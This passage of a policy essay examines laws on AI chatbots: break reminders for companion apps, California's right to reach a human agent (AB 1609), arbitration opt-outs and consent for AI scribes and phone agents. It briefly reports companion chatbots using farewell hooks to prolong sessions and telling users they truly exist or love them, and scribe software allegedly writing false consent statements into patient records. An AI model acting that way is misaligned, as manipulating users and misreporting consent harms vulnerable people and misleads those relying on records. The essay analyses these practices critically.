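The three-hour threshold can also miss a common pattern of heavy use. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people use a chatbot, and how that changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length does. A teenager who opens a companion 12 times a day for 15 minutes each time spends three hours with it, but she never sees a reminder if the operator counts each visit separately.

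### Could a reminder hurt lonely users?

In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding people that a chatbot isn't human may do harm (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). People in relationships with chatbots already know the chatbot isn't human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding deepens attachment. Reminding an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human could make them feel more alone, and the researchers fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

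The first step of the argument has good support. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98 percent of participants who saw no label still knew they had talked to an AI. The step from there to harm is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the notices these laws require. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts and call for research on when to send them.

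Their objection also applies only to the part of California's notice that says the chatbot is not human, not to the part that suggests a break. An operator worried about the first part could word it gently and keep it out of a conversation about loneliness. The law leaves some room for that, since it requires the notice at least every three hours but doesn't prescribe its wording.

Knowing that a companion is software also doesn't protect people from everything it tells them. Chen and Hiniker report that one woman's companion assured her that it truly existed, and that another participant concluded from her companion's promises that he "probably really did love me". A correction helps someone who has heard such claims, but preventing the claims, as New York's law tries to do for children, would be better than correcting them every three hours.

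A notice might do more good if it told people something they didn't know. In the same labelling experiment, telling participants that the chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. The equivalent for a companion chatbot would be a line saying that the company earns more the longer the user stays. This idea fits the finding that people who notice the manipulation are less susceptible to it, but nobody appears to have tried such a line when users say goodbye.

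### Minutes are a poor measure

In the farewell experiments, the hook multiplied the time people spent without making them enjoy it more, so a company shouldn't read longer use as satisfaction. A message saying "I'm leaving now" counts towards engagement as much as any other. OpenAI says it judges ChatGPT by whether people return (9to5Mac, *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, 2025). That measure removes the incentive to drag out a session, but the study of young adults links frequent return to dependence.

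Shorter use isn't a reliable sign of success either. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for 21 days. As summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. Other work finds that companions can relieve loneliness, at least briefly. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that outcomes depend on how people use a chatbot and how vulnerable they are. A reminder that cut everyone's use by ten minutes might therefore help some users and deprive others of comfort.

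A better test would measure whether people left when they meant to, whether they were glad afterwards, and how they were doing weeks later.

### A reminder with nobody behind it

The bank's customer who types AGENT reaches a specialist, but a lonely teenager who accepts a companion chatbot's suggestion to take a break is left alone with the problem that brought her there. She could already leave the chat, so the reminder gives her no new option. This may be why she comes back, and it would make the reminder look ineffective even if its wording were perfect.

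*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) found similar evidence in users' own accounts of trying to stop. All four people who had relied on a chatbot for company said that making real connections helped, while all three who had used one for escapist role-play said it did not. Seven cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the right alternative depends on what the person was getting from the chatbot. For role-players, writing or gaming may be a better substitute than contacting a friend.

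Crisis referrals come closer to a handoff than break reminders do. OpenAI lists its break reminders alongside wider access to hotlines and training that guides distressed users towards professional care, and SB 243 includes both a reminder and a referral. But the user still has to make the call, and referrals are for emergencies, so a teenager who is lonely but not in crisis gets only the reminder.

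A chatbot could encourage a user to talk to someone she knows, but it would have to keep doing so after she says no. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots on mental health conversations with teenagers. When the teenager declined help from other people, the rate at which chatbots failed to address reliance on the AI rose by 17.6 percentage points. When the chatbots were given added instructions about teenage users, it rose by only 1.6 points.

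## Laws that give customers a right to reach a human

From 1 January 2027, large companies in California must give customers a way to ask for a person and make an effort to provide one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) on 28 September 2026, promising "Less time running in circles with customer service chatbots" (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026). The signed act is much weaker than the first version and doesn't require companies to tell customers they can ask for a person.

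### Who can ask for a person

The act covers companies with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). These companies must comply even if they have only a phone menu and no chatbot. Customers have the right to reach a human if they live in California, which the act determines by the address on their account. It is unclear how the act treats people without an account, who may include those asking about a first loan.

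The act covers only services that customers pay for. It excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option" with a paid upgrade. A music app's owner could argue that this wording also excludes paying subscribers, though the legislature probably meant to exclude only the free version.

The act exempts several services that supporters cited when arguing for it. Rick Chavez Zbur, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, named health care and utilities among the services where failing to reach a person can do serious harm. Yet the act exempts hospitals for almost everything patients might call about, including appointments and billing, as well as phone and water services that comply with state utility rules. It also exempts credit bureaus, although someone disputing an error in her credit report has a good reason to want to talk to a person.

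### What happens after she asks

If a customer of a large bank asks for a person at 10 on a Tuesday morning, the bank must make a good-faith effort either to connect her within 15 minutes or to give her an appointment within one business day. The bank can choose which, so she may have to wait until Wednesday morning for a call even if her card is blocked. Once she reaches someone, the bank must try to keep any further wait under 15 minutes and her total wait under an hour.

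These duties apply only during the company's normal customer service hours. If a customer's card stops working at 2 am, the act doesn't help them until the bank's staff are back. The 15-minute limit also doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

The act requires the agent to be a human who provides customer service, but doesn't require the agent to have the power to fix the problem. In a June letter, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked legislators to clarify whether the agent could be any live representative or had to be a qualified one. The signed text doesn't mention qualifications, so an agent who can only read out the help page seems to be enough. The act also doesn't require the chatbot to pass on what the customer has told it, and it allows the chatbot to try to talk her out of leaving while she waits.

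### From five minutes to fifteen

CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces each version of the bill with the changes marked. The table compares the version of 19 March with the signed act.

| | March version | Signed act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | Good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Longest single hold | 5 minutes | Good-faith effort to keep it to 15 minutes |
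| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | Good-faith effort to keep it to one hour |
| Phone service | Online companies had to offer it | Not required of companies without it on 1 January 2027, if customers can reach an agent promptly another way |
| Complaints about not reaching a person | Companies had to have a process | No requirement |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation, for a pattern of violations | Up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one |

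The penalty is the one item in the table that became stricter in some respects, since prosecutors no longer have to show a pattern.

In April the legislature raised the limit to 15 minutes and added the good-faith standard. That version still required the company to estimate the wait, and it let customers choose between waiting and making an appointment, and between text, email and phone. By the end of June those customer provisions were gone, and the company could choose between a connection and an appointment.

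Another change, on 13 August, dropped "clear and conspicuous" from the requirement that companies provide a "simple, clear and conspicuous" way to ask for a person. Under the signed act, a company complies if its system responds to commonly understood commands, menu selections or spoken requests. The bank's chat window could therefore say "I am an AI" without telling customers that they can type AGENT to reach a person, as long as typing the word works. Companies with a customer service phone line must still post the number clearly on their websites.

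Customers could lose much of the benefit because of this omission. A hidden command can't reassure people as the credit union's phone number may have done, and it will mostly help customers who already know to type "agent" to a chatbot.

### Good faith, and who checks

A company meets the good-faith standard by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. The act doesn't specify what share of customers must reach someone in time, so a bank that plans its staffing sensibly but misses the limit every Monday morning may be complying, and could cite its staffing plan as a defence. The good-faith standard doesn't weaken the duty to provide a way to ask for a human or the ban on passing off a chatbot as one. The act also excuses companies when emergencies, outages or other unforeseen circumstances prevent them from complying.

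The penalties depend on what counts as one violation, which the act doesn't define. If a prosecutor could count only one violation for a badly run phone line, the maximum first penalty of $5,000 would be 0.001 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. If each affected customer counted as a separate violation, 1,000 customers could bring penalties of up to about $10 million.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the act, so a customer stuck in a chatbot loop can't sue under it. California's companion chatbot law, by contrast, lets injured users sue. The Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that the state's Department of Justice would need at least a few hundred thousand dollars a year to enforce AB 1609 and would probably spend nothing if it chose not to, according to CalMatters.

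Prosecutors may also struggle to prove that a company is breaking the rules. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that the March version didn't require companies to record or report response times. The attorney general would have had to build a case from complaints alone. The first draft, in January, had called for companies to track their compliance, but later versions left this out. The legislature has since removed the complaints process and the attorney general's power to write detailed rules, which makes the problem worse.

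### The case for the law

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur argued that automated systems misunderstand complicated problems, repeat scripted answers and cut people off. He said that "people deserve access to human support when it matters" (Zbur's office, 2026). The bill's sponsor, the union Communications Workers of America, District 9, made a similar argument about customers and added that chatbots risk displacing the workers who serve them.

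A law that makes companies keep staff would help the union's members whether or not customers got better service. The claim that it would help customers therefore needs other evidence, such as the call-centre survey, in which live agents solved far more problems than chatbots did.

Companies might not fix customer service without a law, even when customers are dissatisfied. Doctorow (2026) argues in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* that companies use AI for tasks they don't care about doing well, and that customer service is one of these tasks for most large firms. This is too sweeping to describe every company, since the call-centre simulations suggest that getting people to staff faster after a failed chat can save money. But it fits companies whose customers can't easily leave, such as a bank that holds someone's mortgage.

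### The case against it

The opponents included banks, insurers, car rental firms and technology companies. In an April letter about the five-minute version, CalChamber argued that time limits would stress agents, rush them into mistakes and compromise data security. The coalition it led also objected that phone service isn't always better, because callers may have to upload documents to prove their identity and companies may store sensitive details in call recordings.

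The objection to compulsory phone lines was good, and the legislature dropped the requirement. The argument about rushed agents is weaker, because the act limits how long customers wait, not how long agents may talk to them. Agents would feel rushed if the company didn't hire enough of them. Hiring enough would cost the company money, and customers would probably pay for some of it through higher prices.

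Opponents also said that a single time limit would stop companies from dealing with urgent cases first. The appointment option largely answers this, because a bank can connect a fraud victim immediately and offer next-day calls to people who want to change their address. But the act doesn't require banks to use appointments that way, so a bank could offer them to everyone, including fraud victims.

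Internet Works, a trade group for online companies, argued that the bill would discourage helpful AI. According to its statement in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), a company that gave a chatbot to a few users might have to provide human support to all its users, including those who pay nothing, so companies would fall back on help pages and forums. The signed act meets part of this objection by excluding free services. A company also gains nothing by dropping its chatbot, because the duties apply with or without one. But Internet Works was right to worry that the law could push companies towards worse channels, because they could gain by steering customers to email and web forms, which have no 15-minute limit.

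BSA, which represents software companies, objected that the exemption for business customers covers only phone or chat lines that the general public doesn't use. A company that serves consumers and businesses through the same help line may therefore have to split it or apply the rules to everyone.

The Reason Foundation instead proposed judging companies by whether they resolve customers' problems, regardless of whether a human or an AI does it. That would suit customers who ask for a person only because they want their problem solved, but not those who want a human for other reasons, as the job seekers seemed to. This standard would also need the data that the Reason Foundation found missing from the bill. When a company closes a chat and records the problem as solved, the customer may just have given up.

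A better chatbot would also make AB 1609 cheaper to obey. If the chatbot solved nearly every problem, few customers would ask for a person, and the company would need few staff to answer them in time.

### What the surveys could and couldn't show

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis opened by saying that chatbots are increasingly common and that "everybody hates them". The surveys behind the bill are too weak to support the second claim.

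The most relevant figures come from an Ipsos survey cited in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). In it, 35 percent of respondents said that chatbots solved their problems effectively, and 88 percent preferred to talk to a human. The 35 percent figure is close to the chatbots' success rate in the call-centre survey, which makes it more believable, though both describe chatbots from 2024 or earlier. The 88 percent figure is less useful because respondents weren't choosing between waiting for a human and using a chatbot immediately. In the Gartner survey, about half of customers said they would have used a chatbot if the company had offered one.

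The Senate analysis also cited a Data for Progress poll in which 70 percent of Americans found it frustrating to deal with automated phone systems instead of live staff. Those systems include old touch-tone menus, so this isn't a finding about AI. The question also didn't mention any wait to reach live staff.

In the third survey, a company did ask 594 consumers about waiting. The results appeared in a Forbes article by Ori Faran. Of the respondents, 81 percent would rather wait a minute or more for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. The figures on longer waits could have been more useful to the legislature. Of that 81 percent, 12 percent would wait more than five minutes and 16 percent would wait 11 minutes or more. If these are separate groups, as they seem to be, only about 23 percent of all respondents would wait more than five minutes, and about 13 percent would wait 11 or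 more.

The survey supports the original five-minute limit much better than the final one. If people behave as they say, most of those who prefer a person will give up within 15 minutes. Some will go back to the chatbot, and the company may then count them as customers who chose it.

None of the surveys measured how many people use an exit when they have one, or whether it solves their problem. Companies could have supplied that information if the act had made them keep records.

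### Other laws that require a person to answer

California's earlier AB 578 is narrower than AB 1609. It requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a person when automated help can't resolve a problem, while AB 1609 lets customers ask for a person without trying the chatbot first. AB 578 passed the Assembly in 2025 by 63 votes to 2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB578* (2025).

A 2025 bill in Congress, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would go further in one respect, by letting customers leave a human agent abroad as well as an AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, agents would have to disclose where they are or whether they are AI, and transfer customers to a call centre in the United States on request. The bill would protect American jobs as much as it would protect customers from AI. It hadn't become law when the committee wrote its analysis in June 2026.

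Spain's customer service law, passed in December 2025 with a year for companies to adapt, sets a firmer standard. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. They may not rely on automated answering alone, and customers can ask for a person. Companies must answer 95 percent of calls within three minutes on average. A regulator can check a company's records against that number, whereas under AB 1609 a California prosecutor has to argue that the company's efforts were unreasonable. But a fast answer from someone who can't help would still count toward the Spanish target.

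The European Union's rule covers fewer situations. Under Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since June 2026, member states must give people buying financial services at a distance a right to human intervention when the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. They have the right before they sign the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. A customer who doesn't understand what she is about to buy can therefore get an explanation from a person while it can still change her decision. The directive sets no deadline in minutes, and it doesn't cover non-financial requests such as returning a washing machine. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission has been preparing, could extend the right to other purchases, but only after the EU adopts it and it begins to apply.

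### A right that only has to be mentioned

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers must have the tool audited for bias and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or a disability accommodation, but the city's rules state that employers don't have to provide an alternative process.

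An applicant with a disability may still benefit, because other laws can entitle her to an accommodation and she can learn from the notice how to request one. Other applicants may follow the instructions and get nothing, or even end up worse off if the employer holds the request against them. The employer has a record that it gave notice, which it may try to use as a defence in court.

AB 1609 has the opposite weakness. It requires companies to connect customers to a person if they ask, though perhaps not until the next day, but it doesn't require companies to tell customers about this option. A customer who knows to ask is better off than a job applicant who has instructions for requesting something the employer can refuse, but the right does little for customers who don't know about it. The April version of AB 1609 would have helped both groups of customers by requiring companies to make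 the option conspicuous, estimate the wait and try to connect people within 15 minutes.

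## When an opt-out or a consent form protects the company

New York employers can't be sure that a notice will help them in court. An opt-out did help Uber in a 2016 case about its contracts with drivers. The case shows how a right to opt out that few people use can protect a company against those who don't use it, though it wasn't about AI.

### Uber's 30-day opt-out

An arbitration clause is an agreement to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Companies often combine it with a ban on class actions, in which many people with similar claims sue together. The ban matters most for small claims. A driver with a $500 claim might get something from a class action without doing any work, but she is unlikely to bring a case alone.

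Uber's drivers had to accept an arbitration clause on their phones before they could work, and then had 30 days to opt out. Under the 2013 contract, they had to deliver the request to Uber's office in person or by overnight courier. The 2014 contract let them send an email.

Two drivers, Abdul Kadir Mohamed and Ronald Gillette, sued over background checks and argued that the arbitration clause was unconscionable, which would allow a court to refuse to enforce it. *Ninth Circuit Sends Uber Driver Claims to Arbitration* (2016), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that California law requires two kinds of unfairness for a clause to be unconscionable. Procedural unconscionability means the contract came about unfairly, for example because the stronger side hid a term or refused to negotiate. Substantive unconscionability means the term itself is too harsh or one-sided.

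The trial judge, Edward Chen, found both. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Uber Major Victory in Arbitration Agreement Fight*, he objected to the fine print, the courier rule and the arbitration fees that drivers might have to pay. He had doubts even about the 2014 contract, although he thought its opt-out was conspicuous. The law professor Jeff Sovern quotes his reasoning that drivers could assume Uber preferred arbitration, because arbitration was the default. Chen took this argument from *Gentry*, in which the California Supreme Court found some procedural unfairness in an employer's clause despite a 30-day opt-out.

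Uber appealed and won on this point in the Ninth Circuit, in *Mohamed v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2016). The judges held that Uber hadn't imposed the clause on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, because drivers could opt out of it. They accepted that opting out by courier was more trouble than by email, but noted, in the opinion Borel (2016) quotes, that some drivers had opted out and that Uber had honoured their requests. They also didn't object that Uber had buried the opt-out in the contract, because people who sign a contract can't complain that they didn't know its terms.

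The court found no procedural unfairness, so it never considered whether the terms were too harsh. Mondaq's *Yes, I Agree*, a commentary by lawyers, calls the opt-out crucial to the decision. The few drivers who opted out therefore helped bind the others to the terms, including those who had never seen the opt-out.

### How many drivers opted out

A separate class action over whether drivers were employees gives a rough upper limit on the opt-out rate. In 2016 Uber proposed a settlement covering about 385,000 drivers in California and Massachusetts, which Chen rejected as inadequate. The settlement that ended the case in 2019 covered about 13,600, or 3.5 percent as many. According to Jalopnik's *Why A Judge Made Uber Create An Email Address*, only drivers who had opted out or had worked for Uber before July 2013, when it had no mandatory clause, could share the money. The opt-out rate was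 therefore probably below 3.5 percent, about as low as for the electricity plans in Sacramento.

Credit card customers seem to notice such opt-outs even less. In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a survey of about 1,000 cardholders. Only one of those whose contracts let them opt out of arbitration remembered being offered the chance.

Uber's drivers also had to decide whether to opt out before they had a dispute. *Sena v. Uber Technologies Incorporated et al*, a later case, describes new terms that appeared when drivers opened the app and that they had to accept to continue driving. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' group, considers Uber's terms hard to read and the opt-out process difficult, so its page *Don't let Uber take away your rights!* offers a form that writes the opt-out email.

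The drivers who opted out did well from a 2019 settlement of $20 million, or about $1,470 for each driver it covered, before legal fees. Other drivers argued that the lead plaintiffs had opted out on behalf of everyone. The Ninth Circuit rejected this too, the law firm Seyfarth reports, because nothing authorised the plaintiffs to do so.

But the clause didn't fully protect Uber. More than 60,000 drivers filed individual arbitration claims, and Uber estimated in its 2019 share prospectus that settling most of them would cost $146 million to $170 million. Lawyers had to organise those claims one driver at a time, which they would be less likely to do for people with smaller losses.

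OpenAI's terms of December 2024 also gave users 30 days to opt out of arbitration through an online form. If a bank put such a clause in its chatbot's terms, a customer who typed AGENT to leave the chatbot would still have agreed to arbitration unless she found and used the separate opt-out.

### Patients who learned more about the AI

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to a medical visit and draft the doctor's notes. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a trial of these scribes at NYU Langone Health in New York. The researchers surveyed 103 patients whose visits had used a scribe, and observed and interviewed 18 clinicians.

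When patients received basic information about the tool, 84 (82 percent) consented. When they received details of its AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55 percent) consented. If the same people answered both times, as seems likely, at least 27 patients, about a third of those who had agreed, changed their minds.

Although 75 percent of patients were comfortable with their doctor using the tool, 59 percent didn't want the vendor to have their data. Nearly all of them said that who could access the recordings mattered to their decision.

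The survey probably overstates how many patients would refuse in a clinic. Participants had an hour to think, were mostly university graduates and received $30. The longer description may also have alarmed people by drawing attention to risks they would otherwise have accepted. The study wasn't an experiment, so it can't show exactly what caused the drop.

Actual refusals are much rarer. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from the Kaiser Permanente health system in California on more than 2.5 million uses of AI scribes. Fewer than 0.5 percent of patients refused when clinics told them about the scribe through signs or a spoken explanation.

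As with the households in Sacramento, a low refusal rate doesn't show that everyone else agreed. Some patients may have missed the sign, and others may have felt unable to object. One physician in the New York study asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Some clinicians in that study relied on a "gut feeling" about which patients wouldn't like the tool. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* describes physicians who sometimes chose not to mention it. If clinicians don't use the tool with those patients, the refusal rate leaves out the people most likely to refuse.

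A hospital could still cite such a rate to show that its patients consent, but the rate is weak evidence that they understood a private company would receive the recording.

Lawrence and colleagues recommend an opt-in, with information before the visit and a second chance to decide just before it starts. They also suggest letting patients accept the scribe for routine visits but not for mental health appointments. This would address a problem with recording, since 35 percent of the patients said they would censor themselves when discussing mental health and 41 percent when discussing sexual health.

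### Notes that recorded consent

In November 2025 a patient, Jose Saucedo, sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group. According to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025), Sharp had started using scribe software called Abridge that April. Saucedo says he discovered the recording when he read the notes from a July appointment. His lawsuit alleges that the software automatically added statements to patients' records that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", although nobody had asked them.

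The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. It cites damages of $5,000 per violation under state law, ArcaMax reports, so one violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million. A written statement that a patient consented could therefore save a hospital a lot of money, but only if it is true.

Sharp has declined to comment on the lawsuit. The case was still open in spring 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, and no court appears to have decided whether the allegations are true. Abridge's website gives clinicians scripts for asking patients' permission, so the sentence might have been a template that assumed clinicians would ask. If so, careless design would explain the false records better than an attempt to deceive.

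The recording would show whether the doctor asked for consent, but a patient who disputes her consent may not be able to get it, and may have only her memory to set against the hospital's record. Sharp told Saucedo that the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month before deletion, according to the complaint. In a separate case in Washington State, a judge treated recordings of visits as similar to a doctor's handwritten notes and ruled that patients have no right to them, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

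Similar lawsuits have followed. TechTarget reports that in April 2026 patients sued two more Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. In November, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) described a class action over the use of Abridge at Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. The suit alleges that the hospital let Abridge use recordings to improve its products, the kind of detail that made many of the New York patients reluctant.

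### Staying on the line as consent

Sharp's patients rely partly on California's Invasion of Privacy Act, which also affects AI phone agents. One section prohibits recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it, and another prohibits outsiders from intercepting a call without everyone's consent.

The usual defence dates from *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a Supreme Court of California case about a brokerage whose Atlanta staff had recorded calls with clients in California. Daily Journal's *Eavesdropping liability* explains that, according to the court, a business doesn't break the recording rule if it adequately tells everyone at the start of the call that it intends to record. A customer who hears this and stays on the line has in effect consented. Her way out is to hang up, as more than half of the lender's customers did when they learned that a bot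 was calling.

AI phone agents complicate this defence because businesses often get them from other companies. Eliza Taylor rang a Domino's in California to order a pizza, and an automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's. The voice was ConverseNow's AI, which takes orders for restaurants. Taylor gave her name, address and card number, and later sued ConverseNow.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed Taylor's lawsuit against ConverseNow to continue. ConverseNow argued that it was only a tool for Domino's, like a tape recorder. Judge Susan Illston disagreed because ConverseNow could use the calls to improve its own products, which made it a third party to the conversation. ConverseNow also argued that nobody has a privacy interest in pizza toppings, but Taylor had shared her card details too. Illston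 had to assume at this stage that Taylor's account was true, so she didn't decide whether ConverseNow had broken the law.

If her reasoning holds, "I am an AI" may be a poor defence, because it doesn't tell the caller that another company is listening. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, conclude from *Valencia v. Invoca* that a recording notice may not be enough either. In that case, another federal judge in California allowed similar claims against a company that analyses customer calls. Consent matters more under some laws than others. Farley and Saladrigas also describe a federal judge in Illinois who dismissed a claim under the national wiretapping law because analysing calls with AI was part of the phone company's ordinary business.

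Newer lawsuits concern people who never had a chance to accept or refuse any terms. One plaintiff says another person in an online meeting used the note-taking app Granola, which recorded her without her knowledge. An opt-out for Granola's users wouldn't show that she had agreed to anything. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed parts of a case against another note-taking service but let the claims about real-time interception proceed.

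Lawyers who defend companies say openly that consent has legal value. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026), in *The Wave Continues to Build*, advise businesses to obtain and document express consent from everyone before the AI starts processing a call. This would be better for callers than a vague notice, since they would have to agree. But the lawyers don't advise providing a person for callers who refuse, so a restaurant could follow the advice and still leave those callers with no way to order by phone.

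The threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to ask for consent. Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* describes a 2025 bill whose original version would have protected businesses from private lawsuits over interception and recording for commercial purposes. An analysis for the California Assembly (2026) warned that such a broad exemption could protect real privacy violations. The legislature narrowed the bill to a different rule about website tracking, and GovBuddy's *SB 690* lists it as signed. Many companies would have had less reason to notify callers if the original version had passed.

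### Utah's safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from a penalty if it takes a specified step, which in Utah is disclosure. Under Senate Bill 226, which took effect in May 2025, most businesses only have to disclose that a customer is talking to generative AI if she clearly asks. In high-risk interactions, such as when an AI collects health information and gives medical advice, doctors and others in licensed occupations have to tell clients without being asked.

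The state can't penalise a business for breaking these rules if its AI clearly discloses what it is at the start of the interaction and throughout. The AI can do this by saying it is generative AI, an AI assistant or not human. The business doesn't have to offer an exit or a human alternative.

The protection covers only the duty to disclose, and the state can fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation of that duty. If the bank's chatbot misled a customer about a fee, the disclosure wouldn't excuse the bank under Utah's consumer protection laws, and neither would blaming the AI. California's AB 1609 instead protects companies that make good-faith efforts to connect customers to a person.

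Utah's customers do get earlier disclosure in return, because many businesses would otherwise say nothing until asked. A company that expects disclosure to reduce its sales, as it did for the lender with the voice bot, might prefer to wait until a customer asks and then answer honestly, which is also legal for most businesses.

### The case against relying on disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring disclosure usually fail. People face too many notices, don't read most of them and often can't understand or use the ones they do read. Lawmakers keep requiring them because disclosure costs the state little and provokes less opposition than banning a practice. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure can do harm if it replaces better rules or helps companies avoid liability.

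Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. The Ninth Circuit's rule that drivers can't plead ignorance of a contract they signed therefore assumes that people read contracts, which very few do.

The patient survey is partly evidence against Ben-Shahar and Schneider, because more information did change people's answers. But the participants had agreed to spend an hour on the subject, and patients in a waiting room are more like the software shoppers. The survey suggests that patients can use the information if someone gets them to consider it, which a sign on the wall may not do.

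A defender of notice and consent can reply that the process doesn't have to inform everyone to be fair. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines a city that has to move hazardous waste, takes precautions, and warns residents to stay away. If someone ignores the warning out of curiosity and falls ill, she may have no complaint against the city, because it gave her a good enough chance to avoid the harm, even if she never thought carefully about that chance.

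The argument requires an alternative that people can reasonably choose. It works well for a patient whose doctor will write the notes by hand if she objects, without disadvantaging her, but badly for one who would have to find another clinic. Uber's case is harder. In Scanlon's terms, the contract offered drivers a good alternative, since they could opt out for free and keep working, but a poor warning, since few are likely to have known what they were giving up.

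A fair warning also doesn't put every risk on the person who receives it. Scanlon's city still has to handle the waste carefully. A patient who accepts a scribe has agreed to be recorded, but not to bear the harm if the scribe adds a wrong diagnosis to her notes. Most of the New York patients saw it this way. If the tool led to medical errors, 64 percent would hold the physician responsible, and 77 percent would hold the vendor responsible for a data breach. A form that also waived those claims would need a much stronger justification than the convenience of automatic notes.

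### Motive and what can be judged without it

Internal documents would be the best evidence of why a company offers an exit. They might show that the company tested several notices and picked the one that led the fewest people to opt out, or that its lawyers asked for a consent record that nobody checked. Such documents usually become public only through lawsuits. Outsiders can more easily see changes in the exit. Uber's email address, for instance, is weak evidence that the company wanted to give drivers a choice if a judge made Uber create it, as Jalopnik's title indicates.

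Another test is what a company does where the law requires less. If a hospital group operating in several states requested consent only where everyone has to agree to a recording, that would suggest it is mainly worried about lawsuits. NYU Langone's policy was to ask every patient, although New York's recording law requires the consent of only one person in the conversation, who could be the doctor. That is evidence that the hospital wasn't only trying to avoid lawsuits under the recording law, but it may still have had malpractice or medical privacy claims in mind.

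Some important questions can be answered without knowing the company's motives. A bank can ask customers afterwards what they thought they had agreed to, and measure how long it takes them to reach a person. Its customers' lawyers can read the terms to see whether customers give up a right to sue by staying in the chat.

A hospital can also check whether its consent records are accurate. It might phone 200 patients whose notes record consent and ask whether anyone had mentioned the scribe. If 40 said no, some of them might have forgotten, so the hospital would need to listen to the recordings of those 40 visits before the vendor deleted them.
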